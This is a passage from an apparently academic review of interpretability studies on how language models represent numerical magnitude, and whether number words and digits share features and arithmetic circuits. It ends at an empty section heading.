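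*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* suggests that networks may learn this spacing because of how often people write each number. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of an integer n fell roughly as n to the power −0.77, so numbers ten times larger occurred about a sixth as often. According to efficient coding theory, a system with limited capacity should keep common values further apart than rare ones, and for frequencies like these the best spacing is close to logarithmic. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not train models on text with different number frequencies.

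The models' answers matched Weber's law less consistently. In one task, the models had to pick the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the numbers differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. Llama needed an estimated difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart reliably, which is within the human range of 10 to 25%, but the confidence interval ran from 4 to 36%. Qwen's estimate was similar and even less precise. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference, but it scored only 50% on plain digits because it kept choosing the same answer position, so its errors may have little to do with magnitude.

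Most of the expressions in this task were in words, while the measurements of distance used digits. A shared magnitude code could explain why both results depended on ratios, but so could two separate codes that the model learned from similar statistics.

When people estimate quantities, the spread of their estimates grows in proportion to the quantity, as Weber's law implies. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, looked for this pattern in the same activations by measuring how far the five vectors for each number, one per sentence, were from their average. If the spread for a number n is proportional to n^α, the human pattern corresponds to α = 1. The measured values of α were between −0.03 and −0.05, so the spread shrank slightly as numbers grew. Cacioli concludes that transformers lack the human pattern of noise.

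On a line that is already logarithmic, a fixed distance corresponds to a fixed ratio between numbers, so a constant spread (an α of 0) is enough to produce Weber's law. This makes an α of 1 the wrong standard. Judged against an α of 0, the overall spread was close to the human pattern, but along the main magnitude direction the fitted spread at 1,000 was between a quarter and just over half of the spread at 1. Also, the spread across the five sentences measures how much context changes a vector, which isn't the same as random noise. Common numbers varied more, probably because people use them in more varied contexts.

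The study of Weber's law also tested whether models use the magnitude direction. It pushed Llama's activations along this direction during comparisons and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. At layer 5, the push changed the probabilities by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one.

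One possible explanation is that the model has already used the number by layer 23. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that replacing activations at a number's own tokens in Mistral strongly affected the answer before layer 14 but had very little effect after layer 20, by which point the information that mattered was at the end of the prompt. The magnitude direction is also uncertain, because the study fitted it to 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a perfect fit is almost guaranteed. It did roughly match the direction in which the numbers varied most, which is somewhat reassuring.

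### One probe for two notations

Yuchi and colleagues came closer to testing whether models represent magnitude independently of format. They paired a number in scientific notation with one in decimal notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The numbers had 2 to 9 digits before conversion. The researchers trained linear probes on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict log₂ of each number from the activations at its last token.

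In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on both notations reached an R² above 0.998 on new numbers, with a median error of about 2.3%, which for 570 means an estimate of roughly 557 or 583. Length alone would again give an R² near 0.99 on these numbers, but the errors would be larger, so the probe must also have used some information about the leading digits.

The probe was much less accurate on numbers in scientific papers. After training on 4,000 samples from papers, it had an R² of 0.51 and a median error of 19%, so half of its predictions for a number like 570 would fall outside the range from about 480 to 680. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers have many different roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces. This would count somewhat against a general magnitude code, which should represent size the same way whatever the number's role.

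The transfer test is more informative than either of these results. R² dropped to 0.56 when a probe trained on decimals was applied to scientific notation, and to 0.34 when a probe trained on scientific notation was applied to decimals. If the notations shared a magnitude code, and nothing else interfered, a probe trained on one should also have worked on the other. The mixed probe could have worked without a shared code by combining two separate directions, one for each notation.

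The two notations may offer different clues to size. The last token of 5.7 × 10² is the exponent, which gives the power of ten directly, while in 580 the model has to infer the power of ten from the number of digits. A probe trained on one notation could rely on a clue that is missing from the other. Still, both transfer scores are well above 0, so the two representations probably share either part of a magnitude direction or all of it with a constant shift.

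The mixed probe shows that one fixed set of weights can recover magnitude from both notations. A later layer could do the same, as Yuchi and colleagues point out, so it could compare numbers across notations without a common code.

### Comparing numbers across notations

The same researchers asked the models directly: "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" With one worked example in the prompt, the seven open models were right only 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Yet a linear classifier trained on activations at the end of the question identified the larger number 93 to 99% of the time. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model whose activations are not public, answered correctly 94% of the time. All the models made perfect comparisons when both numbers were in the same notation.

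The classifier could have succeeded even if the models had not made the comparison. Since a is larger than b exactly when log a − log b is positive, a linear classifier could do the subtraction itself if both magnitudes were available. To check this, the researchers compared the two numbers using their magnitude probe's predictions, which did no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. In four of the seven models, the classifier did much better on close pairs, which suggests that those models had already done at least part of the comparison.

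The gap between the classifier's accuracy and that of the models' own answers partly results from the prompt. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always gave the second number, which was also the correct choice in the worked example. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 switched to always giving the first. Providing up to five examples improved every model, although the open ones remained near chance on pairs of very close numbers. The classifier was also trained on 8,000 pairs with correct answers, while each model had a single example in the original prompt.

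Fine-tuning the models on the same training pairs removed most of the gap. In a second version, the researchers added a penalty for mistakes made by the comparison classifier, which they attached to a layer 90% of the way through the network:

total loss = language-modelling loss + 0.02 × classifier loss

This rewards the model for giving the right answer and for making the comparison easy to read from its activations. The table shows the percentage correct at each stage.

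| Model | Classifier on original model | Original answers | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with classifier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
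| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

The classifier loss raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on average, but DeepSeek's Qwen-based model gained 11 points, Llama 2 hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues present this as evidence that better internal magnitude representations improve a model's answers. But adding a loss for the magnitude of each number did not help, and they think this is because the magnitudes were already accurate enough on this dataset. So the extra accuracy came from training the model to represent which number is larger, and there is no sign that the model developed a more general magnitude code.

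### A separate code, or size information within the symbols?

The best evidence that models use a representation of size comes from another experiment by Zhu and colleagues. They pushed Mistral's activations in layers 14 to 19 along the direction that their probe used to read the answer to a sum. The model then gave a larger answer 73% of the time. For 2936 + 3519, for example, it wrote 12515 instead of 6455. This shows that the direction influences the size of the answer, though the researchers counted any larger answer as a success, however much larger it was.

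However, the model seems to use digits for the numbers being added. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral the sum 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activations at the 7 with those from the third 9 of 9999. The model has processed "999" by that point in 9999, and probes can recover the value of the digits so far. If the model had used that value, it should have treated 5678 as 9998. Instead it wrote 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, so only the tens digit of the first number had changed.

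The form of the numeral also affects comparisons. With a pure logarithmic magnitude code, pairs of numbers with the same ratio should be equally easy to compare. Cacioli measured how strongly models preferred one answer over the other when asked which of two numbers was larger. For pairs with the same ratio, Llama 3's preference was stronger when one number had one digit and the other had two (8.4 against 7.8 on the model's internal scale). Four of the other five models showed the same effect.

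Changing the unit of measurement also varies the form of a quantity without changing its size. In the Weber's law study, the vectors for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less similar than those for different durations in the same unit. The models also performed at chance when comparing durations or distances in mixed units. The vectors could differ because they encode the unit as well as a shared magnitude, but the chance performance suggests that the models could not use any shared magnitude to make the comparison.

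AlQuabeh and colleagues used prompts without numerals, asking for celebrities' birth years and recording the activations at the question mark, before the model had written anything. A probe's predictions were well ordered by year in Llama 3.1 8B (0.84) but not in Llama 3.2 1B (0.03). The larger model's activations therefore contain information about a year that has not yet appeared in any format. However, the probe may have picked up only the period in which each person was famous, and the model was about to write the year in digits.

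Direct comparisons of words and digits are rare. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* compared phrases such as "five meters" and "5 meters" in 24 embedding models and found that the embeddings barely reflected their equivalence. In one recent model, "one" was about as similar to 0 as to 1, and "nine liters" was unlike every quantity in digits, including 9 liters. An older model matched most words to the right digits. These models are trained to measure the similarity of whole texts, so their final vectors could differ even if an earlier layer represents the same magnitude for both forms.

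A digit representation that includes size information fits the results so far at least as well as a separate magnitude code does. The preregistered plan for the Weber's law study included repeating the measurements with number words such as "forty-seven", but the author did not run that part.

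## Do number words and digits share features?

Researchers have to compare 12 with "twelve" inside the same model to find out whether a feature belongs to digits or to base ten in general. Few have done so, and most of them stopped at nine or twenty, where each number word is usually a single token. Their results suggest that models distinguish the two formats but use some of the same features for both, especially for the last digit. This is closest to a tagged representation, in which each vector is the sum of a format part and a number part that digits and words share.

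### Splitting a token into index and sequence

The most detailed evidence comes from *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023), which studied a different question: how language models continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" or "one, two". In models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, the researchers found attention heads that turn a token into the next one in its sequence. The same head can work on days, months and numbers, so they suspected that it receives a token's position in a common form. Earlier that year, *One is 1* (L, Nanda and colleagues) reported preliminary evidence that digits, number words and months share activation patterns in GPT-2 Small.

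Gould and colleagues examined the vectors that one such head receives in Pythia-1.4B. Each vector was the output of the first MLP layer for a single token, without any surrounding text. The tokens came from eight sequences: the numerals 1 to 200, the words "one" to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", the days, the months, abbreviations of both, and the letters of the alphabet. The researchers proposed that each vector is a sum of two parts, one for the token's index (its position in the sequence) and one for the sequence itself:

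vector("February") = index part(2) + sequence part(months)

To find the two parts, they trained a pair of linear maps, N for the index and D for the sequence, which together always add up to the original vector. They then combined the index part of one token with the sequence part of another. If the proposal is right, the 2 from the numeral "2" and the "number word" part of "nine" should make "two":

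N · vector("2") + D · vector("nine") ≈ vector("two")

The training rewarded combinations that were close to the real vector, decoded to the right token, and had the right effect on the successor head. On 500 held-out token pairs, the combined vector decoded to the right token with an accuracy of 1.00.

This perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new pairs were made up of tokens already used in training. Pythia-1.4B's vectors have 2,048 entries, far more than the number of tokens in the experiment, so the maps could learn a separate split for each token. A suitable pair of maps could decode every combination correctly even if the tokens' vectors were all at right angles to one another and so had nothing in common.

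Roman numerals were a better test because the researchers had left them out of the training. They took the index part of each numeral from I to XII and added the sequence part of the first token in each sequence. The table shows some of the results.

| Numeral | With "1" | With "one" | With "first" | With "January" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 2 | two | second | February |
| VI | 6 | six | sixth | June |
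| I | 9 | nine | ninth | September |
| V | 22 | twenty | second | February |
| X | 24 | twenty | fourth | December |

Gould and colleagues report correct results for every numeral except I, V and X, which are also the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet. A token on its own doesn't show whether the letter or the numeral is meant. So the index part of V was that of the letter, and adding the sequence part of the numerals produced 22.

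Some of the errors also hint at how the index part is built. Combined with "first", which belongs to a sequence of only ten tokens, V became "second" and X became "fourth". V became "Tuesday" with "Monday" and "February" with "January". These results would fit an index part that contains the last digit of 22 or 24 as a separate component, but "December" for X doesn't fit this pattern.

In an informal test, the researchers also tried words that belong to no sequence. Combining the index part of "triangle" with the sequence part of a numeral gave 3, and doing the same with "week" gave 7.

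The split worked less well when the researchers passed the combined vectors through the successor head instead of decoding them directly. The head should have produced the next token in the right sequence. It did so for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the combinations with Roman numerals. Often it produced the right number in the wrong sequence. For example, II combined with "1" should have led to "3" but gave "Third", and VI combined with "one" gave "seventh" instead of "seven". Gould and colleagues suggest that the index map also captured some information about the sequence, which affected the head's output but not the decoder's. The map therefore did not fully separate number from format, though a better map might.

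### Features for the last digit

Gould and colleagues looked for structure within the index part by training a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the same kind of vectors. For each numeral from 0 to 99, they found the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numerals with the same last digit tended to have the same most important feature, so 12, 32 and 92 might all depend on one feature. On average, 58.5% of the numerals with a given last digit had the feature that was most common for that digit. They named the ten resulting features mod-10 features because each corresponds to a remainder after division by 10. They averaged each feature over 100 training runs.

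The autoencoder was trained mostly on numerals, so it could provide little direct evidence about words. Gould and colleagues therefore used two other methods to test whether the last-digit structure carried over to other sequences.

For the first test, they trained a linear probe to read the last digit from the vectors of the numerals 0 to 500. The probe's weights for each digit were fairly similar to the corresponding mod-10 feature, with an average cosine of 0.71. They then applied the probe to 102 other tokens: number words from "one" to "nineteen", ordinals, Roman numerals, months and days. It correctly identified the last digit of the token's index for 94 of them, compared with about ten expected from guessing. The eight errors were "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday", V, X and XV.

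The probe made no errors on number words. It even classified "eleven" as 1 and "twelve" as 2, although neither word contains the name of its last digit. The last-digit feature therefore isn't specific to Arabic digits in this model, at least for numbers below twenty. Fu and colleagues found that models learn this feature partly from the surrounding words, which plausibly explains the result, since 17 and "seventeen" occur in many of the same contexts.

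In a second, causal test, the researchers took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5, added the feature for 7 and passed the result through the successor head. The head scored "eighth" above the other ordinals, as it would for "seventh". When the new last digit was larger than the old one, such edits succeeded in 89% of cases for the numerals 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They also worked for most of the words from "ten" to "twenty". They often failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards larger numbers and the edit was too weak to overcome this. The edits did not work for days or letters.

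A mod-10 feature fits poorly with any of Dehaene's three codes. It groups 2 with 172, which a magnitude code would place far apart, and it applies to the word "twelve", which has no digits. The index part as a whole more closely resembles McCloskey's single abstract representation, because it is exact enough to distinguish all the numerals up to 200 and is largely independent of format. But months and letters have an index too, so the formats may share a position in a sequence rather than a quantity.

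### One layout in two regions

Hu and colleagues studied digits and number words in sentences and much later in the network. They put the numbers 1 to 9, in both formats, into eleven kinds of numerical sentence, with five sentences of each kind. One kind gave the number of objects in a set ("I have a total of 3 apples"). The others covered larger and smaller numbers, addition and multiplication with the number as an input or the result, odd and even numbers, primes, and the next or previous number. The researchers also used 450 real fragments from Wikipedia and 900 with numbers inserted at random. They ran these through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, and took the number's vector from three quarters of the way through the layers.

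Hu and colleagues made t-SNE plots of BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, in which digits and number words fall in separate regions and the numbers from 1 to 9 run in order within each task. They conclude that the models distinguish the two formats but arrange the numbers the same way in both. A second plot, of Qwen2.5-Math only, shows the two formats in nearly parallel layouts. It uses principal components, which makes it more reliable than t-SNE because lines that are parallel in the full space stay parallel in the projection.

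Steps that look parallel in a two-dimensional plot can point in different directions in the full space. Suppose each step from one digit to the next is (1, 0, 1) and each step between number words is (1, 0, −1). These steps are at right angles, but a plot that leaves out the third dimension shows both as (1, 0). Two dimensions capture only a limited share of the variation in the digit and word vectors, so the plot can't show that digits and words use the same direction for number.

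The most quotable figures in the study do not compare the two formats at all. They compare one task with another, using digits only:

| Measure | Between tasks, digits only |
|---|---|
| Subspace overlap | Mostly below 0.2; 0.36 to 0.42 for next and previous number |
| Canonical correlation | Typically 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Procrustes disparity | About 0.010 on average; 0.077 to 0.273 with the numbers shuffled |

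These figures suggest that the digits keep their layout when the task changes, but that the layout lies along different directions. They don't show that the same happens when digits are replaced by words, so that claim rests mainly on the projections. The only figure Hu and colleagues give for each format is sparseness, a measure of how evenly activity is spread over the dimensions, which was 0.137 for digits and 0.156 for words. These similar values don't show that the formats share a code, because two unrelated codes could easily be equally sparse.

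If even the digit 3 is represented in a different subspace when it appears in a different kind of sentence, then a gap between 3 and "three" need not mean that the model has a special code for words. All the numbers in each example sentence are also in the same format, as in "A number bigger than two is three", so some of the apparent difference between 3 and "three" may come from the rest of the sentence.

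### Odd and even in both formats

Dehaene assigns judgements of odd and even to the Arabic-digit code, so it would be notable if a model represented parity in the same way for words as for digits. Hu and colleagues looked for this in Qwen2.5-Math. They found a magnitude axis by regression and a parity axis by taking the difference between the average vectors for odd and even numbers. Odd and even numbers fell on opposite sides of the parity axis, whether they were written as digits or words.

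However, the sentences in this part of the study mention each number's parity. In "The set of odd numbers includes three", the model has already processed "odd" when it reaches "three", and attention can copy that information into the vector for "three". The split between odd and even may therefore reflect the wording of the sentence rather than how the model represents 3. Using sentences that don't mention parity would rule this out.

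The parity axis was also at 88.8 degrees to the magnitude axis. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the two properties independently, but an angle close to 90 degrees is almost guaranteed because the odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5. Subtracting one group's average vector from the other's cancels anything that grows steadily with the number. The axis for primes was at 68.8 degrees to the magnitude axis. Some departure from 90 degrees is expected there, because the primes in this range average 4.25 and the composite numbers average 6.75.

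Gould and colleagues' probe is better evidence that number words and digits share a representation of parity, although the study was not designed to test this. The probe decoded the last digit of number words from vectors with no sentence context, and a number's last digit determines whether it is odd or even.

### How to tell a shared direction from a shared layout

The plots in Hu and colleagues' study fit both a tagged representation and two separate ones with the same layout. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) devised a test that can distinguish the two, though they applied it to sums in text and pictures of sums rather than to digits and number words. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, they found a 22-dimensional subspace for each kind of input in which swapping activations between two problems also swaps the model's answers.

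Reusing the subspace from one kind of input on the other, with the operation unchanged, recovered 53.2% of the effect. Rotating and rescaling the changes to fit raised this to 91.4%. Text and pictures therefore had much the same layout but only partly the same directions.

Without any rotation, recovery should be nearly full if digits and words share a tagged representation, and almost zero if they occupy separate subspaces. Running the same experiment on "17 + 35" and "seventeen plus thirty-five" would be much more informative than another projection.

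### Neurons that respond to 17 and "seventeen"

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, recorded MLP neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters while each model processed "The number is" followed by a number from 1 to 40. They plotted each neuron's activity against the number to get its tuning curve. Some neurons became steadily more or less active as the number grew. Others had a bell-shaped curve that peaked at a particular number, much like the hump of activation in Dehaene's magnitude code.

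The apparent frequency of bell-shaped neurons depends on how researchers select neurons to examine. If they rank neurons by linear correlation with the number, they find only neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls, because a curve that peaks in the middle has a low linear correlation. Wu and colleagues used a quadratic fit instead and found bell-shaped neurons in every model they tested.

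They then asked whether these neurons keep the same tuning curve when the numbers appear as words. A correlation of 1 would mean that the curves for digits and words have exactly the same shape.

| Family | Models | Bell-shaped among the top 30 number neurons | Correlation between digit and word curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
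| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

The correlations cover all the well-tuned bell-shaped neurons in a model, not just those in the top 30. As a baseline, randomly chosen neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51. The bell-shaped neurons' correlations were well above this baseline in Phi but only modestly above it in Ministral, the smaller of the two Mistral models. Wu and colleagues describe the bell-shaped neurons as partly format-invariant, which seems fair.

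If a neuron has similar curves for 17 and "seventeen", that part of the network treats the two formats alike. The two may still not share a direction in the residual stream, because an MLP neuron can read from two separate subspaces. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the neurons with bell-shaped curves affect the model's answers.

Differences between model families may help explain why researchers describe the formats differently. Hu and colleagues based much of their account of separate regions on Qwen2.5-Math, and most Qwen models had weaker correlations between formats than models from other families. Size alone doesn't explain the weak results, since the correlation was 0.55 in the smallest Qwen model, 0.01 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.64 in the 72-billion-parameter model.

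### Where the sharing is weaker

Number words and digits may have little in common when they enter a model. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) compared their input embeddings in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Some digits were close to the matching words, but "ten", "eleven" and "twelve" did not align well with any digit token. This is to be expected, because Llama 2's tokenizer splits 12 into "1" and "2", so 12 has no single embedding that "twelve" could resemble. Any shared representation of 12 and "twelve" would have to form in later layers.

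Number words show some of the wave-like structure found in digits, though not necessarily along the same directions. Štefánik and colleagues fitted their sine-wave probe to nine of the words from "one" to "ten" at a time and tested whether it could identify the word left out. It correctly identified five to eight of the ten words, depending on the model. In the same test with months, it identified 11 of 12.

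Outside language models, changing a number's format can matter more than changing its value. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) reports an example in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates images from text. A linear model applied to the encoded prompt correctly ordered 89% of pairs of number words from "twelve" to "thirty", even though the word being tested was left out of its training data. The network that draws the image made less use of this order. Changing "twenty" to "thirty" altered its output only 0.78 times as much as changing "twenty" to "20", which asks for the same number of objects. For small numbers, changing the value had 2.8 times the effect of changing how it was written.

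### Numbers that a model works out from words

The strongest sign that language models share features between number words and digits beyond twenty involves numbers the model has calculated rather than read. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so one way to answer is to add 6 and 8 and convert 14 into February. They trained probes for periodic features on sums written in digits, such as 6 + 8, and used the probes to alter the activations at the end of each question about months. This shifted the model's answers towards the intended months, although they had to amplify the features tenfold.

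Activation patching gave a similar result. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activations from a month question into a sum written in digits, the model wrote the predicted total, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, including those in which it wrote 114 instead of 14. It never wrote a month. Patching also recovered the correct total, such as 30 for "twenty months after October", from 63% of the questions that the model had answered wrongly.

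By layer 18 of this model, a number that comes from "twenty" and "October" can replace one that comes from digits without carrying over any tendency to answer in months. But these activations are at the last token of the question, where the model has already combined its inputs, so they don't show whether "twenty" and 20 had similar vectors when the model read them.

### Do these findings conflict?

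The studies support different representations partly because they looked at different stages of processing:

| Study | Numbers compared | Place in the model | Representation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gould and colleagues | Numerals to 500 and words to "twenty" | After the first MLP layer, one token at a time | Tagged |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 to 9 in both formats | Three quarters of the way through, in sentences | Tagged or separate |
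| Wu and colleagues | 1 to 40 in both formats | Individual MLP neurons | Partly shared |
| Feucht and colleagues | Totals from digits and from words | Layer 18 of 32, last token | Merged or tagged |

Gould and colleagues' results rule out completely separate codes for the last digit, because their probe transferred from numerals to words. They also rule out a merged code, because the successor head needs information about format to produce "3" after "2" and "three" after "two". Hu and colleagues' plots also rule out a merged code and are compatible with a tag. A tagged representation is therefore enough to explain both sets of results.

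A model could still start with a common number direction and move digits and words apart later. Štefánik and colleagues' probes for the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B did not work well on the first or the last layer. Gould and colleagues measured only the first layer's output, so their result may not hold deeper in the network. In Hu and colleagues' study, the eleven kinds of sentence moved digits into different subspaces, and context could separate digits from words in the same way.

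Evidence from other languages would help show whether the shared part depends on English number words. Štefánik and colleagues point out that Chinese and Japanese often group large numbers by ten thousands rather than thousands, and use both Arabic digits and Chinese numerals. A last-digit feature could work equally well in those languages, but a feature for a group of three digits would match the written 42,000 better than its Chinese name, which means "four ten-thousands, two thousands".

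## Do models calculate with the same components in words and in digits?

A model could represent 42 and "forty-two" with some of the same features and still use different components to add them. Theories of human number processing differ on how format affects calculation. In McCloskey's model, one calculation system handles every format. In Dehaene's, a reader converts "forty-four plus twenty-two" to digits before adding. In Campbell and Clark's, format can affect every stage. A transformer that used the same components to add in words and in digits would fit McCloskey's or Dehaene's model better than Campbell and Clark's.

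### Continuing a sequence

Before researchers made this comparison for sums, *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compared the circuits that continue sequences of digits, number words and months, mostly in GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters). A prompt such as "Ham bought in 2. Egg bought in 3. Steak bought in" had exact counterparts in number words and months. The researchers scored the model by how much more strongly it predicted the correct next item than the last item in the prompt, here 4 rather than 3.

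To find each circuit, they removed attention heads and MLP layers one at a time, replacing each one's output with its average on scrambled sequences such as 8, 1, 4. If the model kept at least 80% of its preference without a component, they left that component out of the circuit.

Heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 were important for all three kinds of sequence. (Head 4.4 is head 4 in layer 4, counting from zero.) Head 4.4 detects ordered sequences. In a prompt with months in order and digits out of order, it linked the months to one another but did not link the digits. Head 7.11 passes information about the most recent members of the sequence to the last token. Head 9.1 is a successor head, the kind that Gould and colleagues found in other models. The next number was among its five strongest outputs for 87% of the numerals from 1 to 97 and 91% of the number words tested, compared with about 3% for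 an average head.

MLP 9, the next layer, seems to do most of the computation that produces the next number. Lan and colleagues compared the residual stream with the vocabulary after every layer to see which token the model would have written if it had stopped there. In nearly all the digit prompts and 91% of the number-word prompts, that token was the last number in the sequence until MLP 9, and the next number afterwards.

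The table shows the percentage of the preference that the model lost without each component. Lan and colleagues removed the heads from the circuit on its own and from the whole model, but they removed the MLP layer only from the whole model.

| Component | Digits, circuit | Words, circuit | Months, circuit | Digits, whole model | Words, whole model | Months, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
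| Head 4.4 | 33 | 34 | 73 | 13 | 52 | 54 |
| Head 7.11 | 42 | 45 | 45 | 47 | 62 | 47 |
| Head 9.1 | 35 | 28 | 43 | 9 | 30 | 44 |
| MLP 9 | – | – | – | 71 | 84 | 84 |

Within the circuits, digits and number words depend on the three heads to a similar extent, but in the whole model, digits depend much less than words on heads 4.4 and 9.1. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model has backup components for digits, which take over when a head is missing.

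The word circuit also contains all but one of the heads in the digit circuit, along with several others. With only the word circuit intact, the model kept 87% of its performance on digits. With only the digit circuit intact, it kept 48% of its performance on words. So GPT-2 Small seems to continue sequences of number words with the components it uses for digits, plus some it doesn't need for digits.

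Part of this overlap comes from the prompts, which used the same sentences in all three formats. Head 0.1, for example, was important for every format but responds to repeated tokens of any kind, such as "bought in". But the prompts can't explain all of the overlap, because head 9.1 produces the next number even when researchers test it on single tokens.

In Llama 2 7B, Lan and colleagues found similar heads, including a successor head. Removing it from the circuits reduced performance by 57% on digits, 40% on number words and 27% on months. Each circuit had 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024 heads, and 16 heads were in all three. Three random sets of that size would share fewer than one head on average.

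They then switched off each circuit's heads while Llama 2 did arithmetic in digits. Without the heads for number words, the model got every two-digit addition wrong, compared with 33% when they switched off 100 random heads. They conclude that counting and arithmetic share circuits. But removing more than 80 heads at once is a crude test. For single-digit addition, removing the heads for months caused more failures (92%) than removing those for digits (62%) or number words (46%), so some of the damage probably had little to do with numbers.

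### The same sums in digits and three languages

The most direct comparison of arithmetic in words and digits comes from de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The problems used only addition and subtraction, each with two or three numbers of two or three digits, and half required carrying. The models came from six families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt included one worked example in the same format.

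To locate the circuit for each format, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. They paired each problem with a version in which plus and minus were swapped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and recorded the model's answer to each. They then measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other on any input z:

preference(z) = log P(answer to the original | z) − log P(answer to the swapped version | z)

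After rescaling this preference to be 1 on the original problem and 0 on the swapped one, they gave each MLP unit a score:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the swapped version) × slope of the preference

The slope measures how much the preference would change if the unit's activation rose slightly. The score therefore estimates the effect of copying that one unit's activation from the original problem into the swapped one. Testing every unit directly would require a separate run for each, while attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per problem.

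De Varda and colleagues based the circuits on the models' own answers, right or wrong, because using the correct answers would identify the units that should produce them, and a model that answers wrongly may be using other units. They defined the circuit for a format as the 1% of units with the highest average scores. It includes only MLP units at the last token of the prompt, so it leaves out the attention heads that move the numbers to that token.

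Overlap here is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. If each circuit has 1,000 units, the English overlap of 0.145 means that they share about 253 units, or a quarter of each circuit. Two random sets of 1,000 units, each 1% of the total, would share about 10, an overlap of 0.005.

| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Overlap with digit circuit | Share of each circuit in common |
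|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

The study measured these accuracies on small base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The models also had to answer at once, without written reasoning. The accuracies therefore do not describe current frontier systems.

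In every model, the English circuit overlapped the most with the digit circuit. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58). The correlation for Italian was 0.47, which is not significant with only 13 models.

An overlap of a quarter is far above chance, but it is hard to say how much overlap to expect. Even circuits located from two different samples of digit problems would not match perfectly. The model also starts to write its answer at the last token, and it needs some different units to write "sixty" than to write 66. Most of the models got most of the problems written in words wrong, so the word circuits partly reflect what a model does when it fails.

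### Which problems the models get right

For each problem, De Varda and colleagues also added up the scores of the units in the digit circuit to measure how much the model used that circuit. Models used it more on the word problems they solved than on those they got wrong. The correlation between use and correctness was significant in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29.

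When a model hardly used its digit circuit, it almost always got the word problem wrong. Heavier use made a right answer more likely but far from certain. This would be expected if the digit circuit performs one necessary step among several, since a model might also misread "forty-four", or calculate correctly and then write the wrong word.

The models failed almost completely on word problems without the digit circuit, which is the study's best evidence against a separate calculator for words. If the models had one, they should have solved at least some of these problems.

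Because attribution patching is an approximation, the researchers checked the result with activation patching. While a model read the swapped problem, they replaced the activations of the digit circuit's units with those from the original problem, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for its original answer. The patching restored more of the preference on problems that the model had answered correctly. This correlation between restoration and correctness was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and was much weaker for random units. The result confirms that the digit circuit has more influence on the problems a model solves, but doesn't show that making a model use the circuit would correct its mistakes.

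Further tests on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the digit circuit isn't unique. When the researchers chose samples with 80% correct answers in every format, the circuit located from any format predicted which problems the model would solve in any other, including from Italian words to digits, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. A circuit located only from digit problems that the model got wrong did not predict success in English (correlation −0.05). Whether the model was calculating successfully therefore seems to matter more than the format used to locate the circuit.

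### Can one circuit replace the other?

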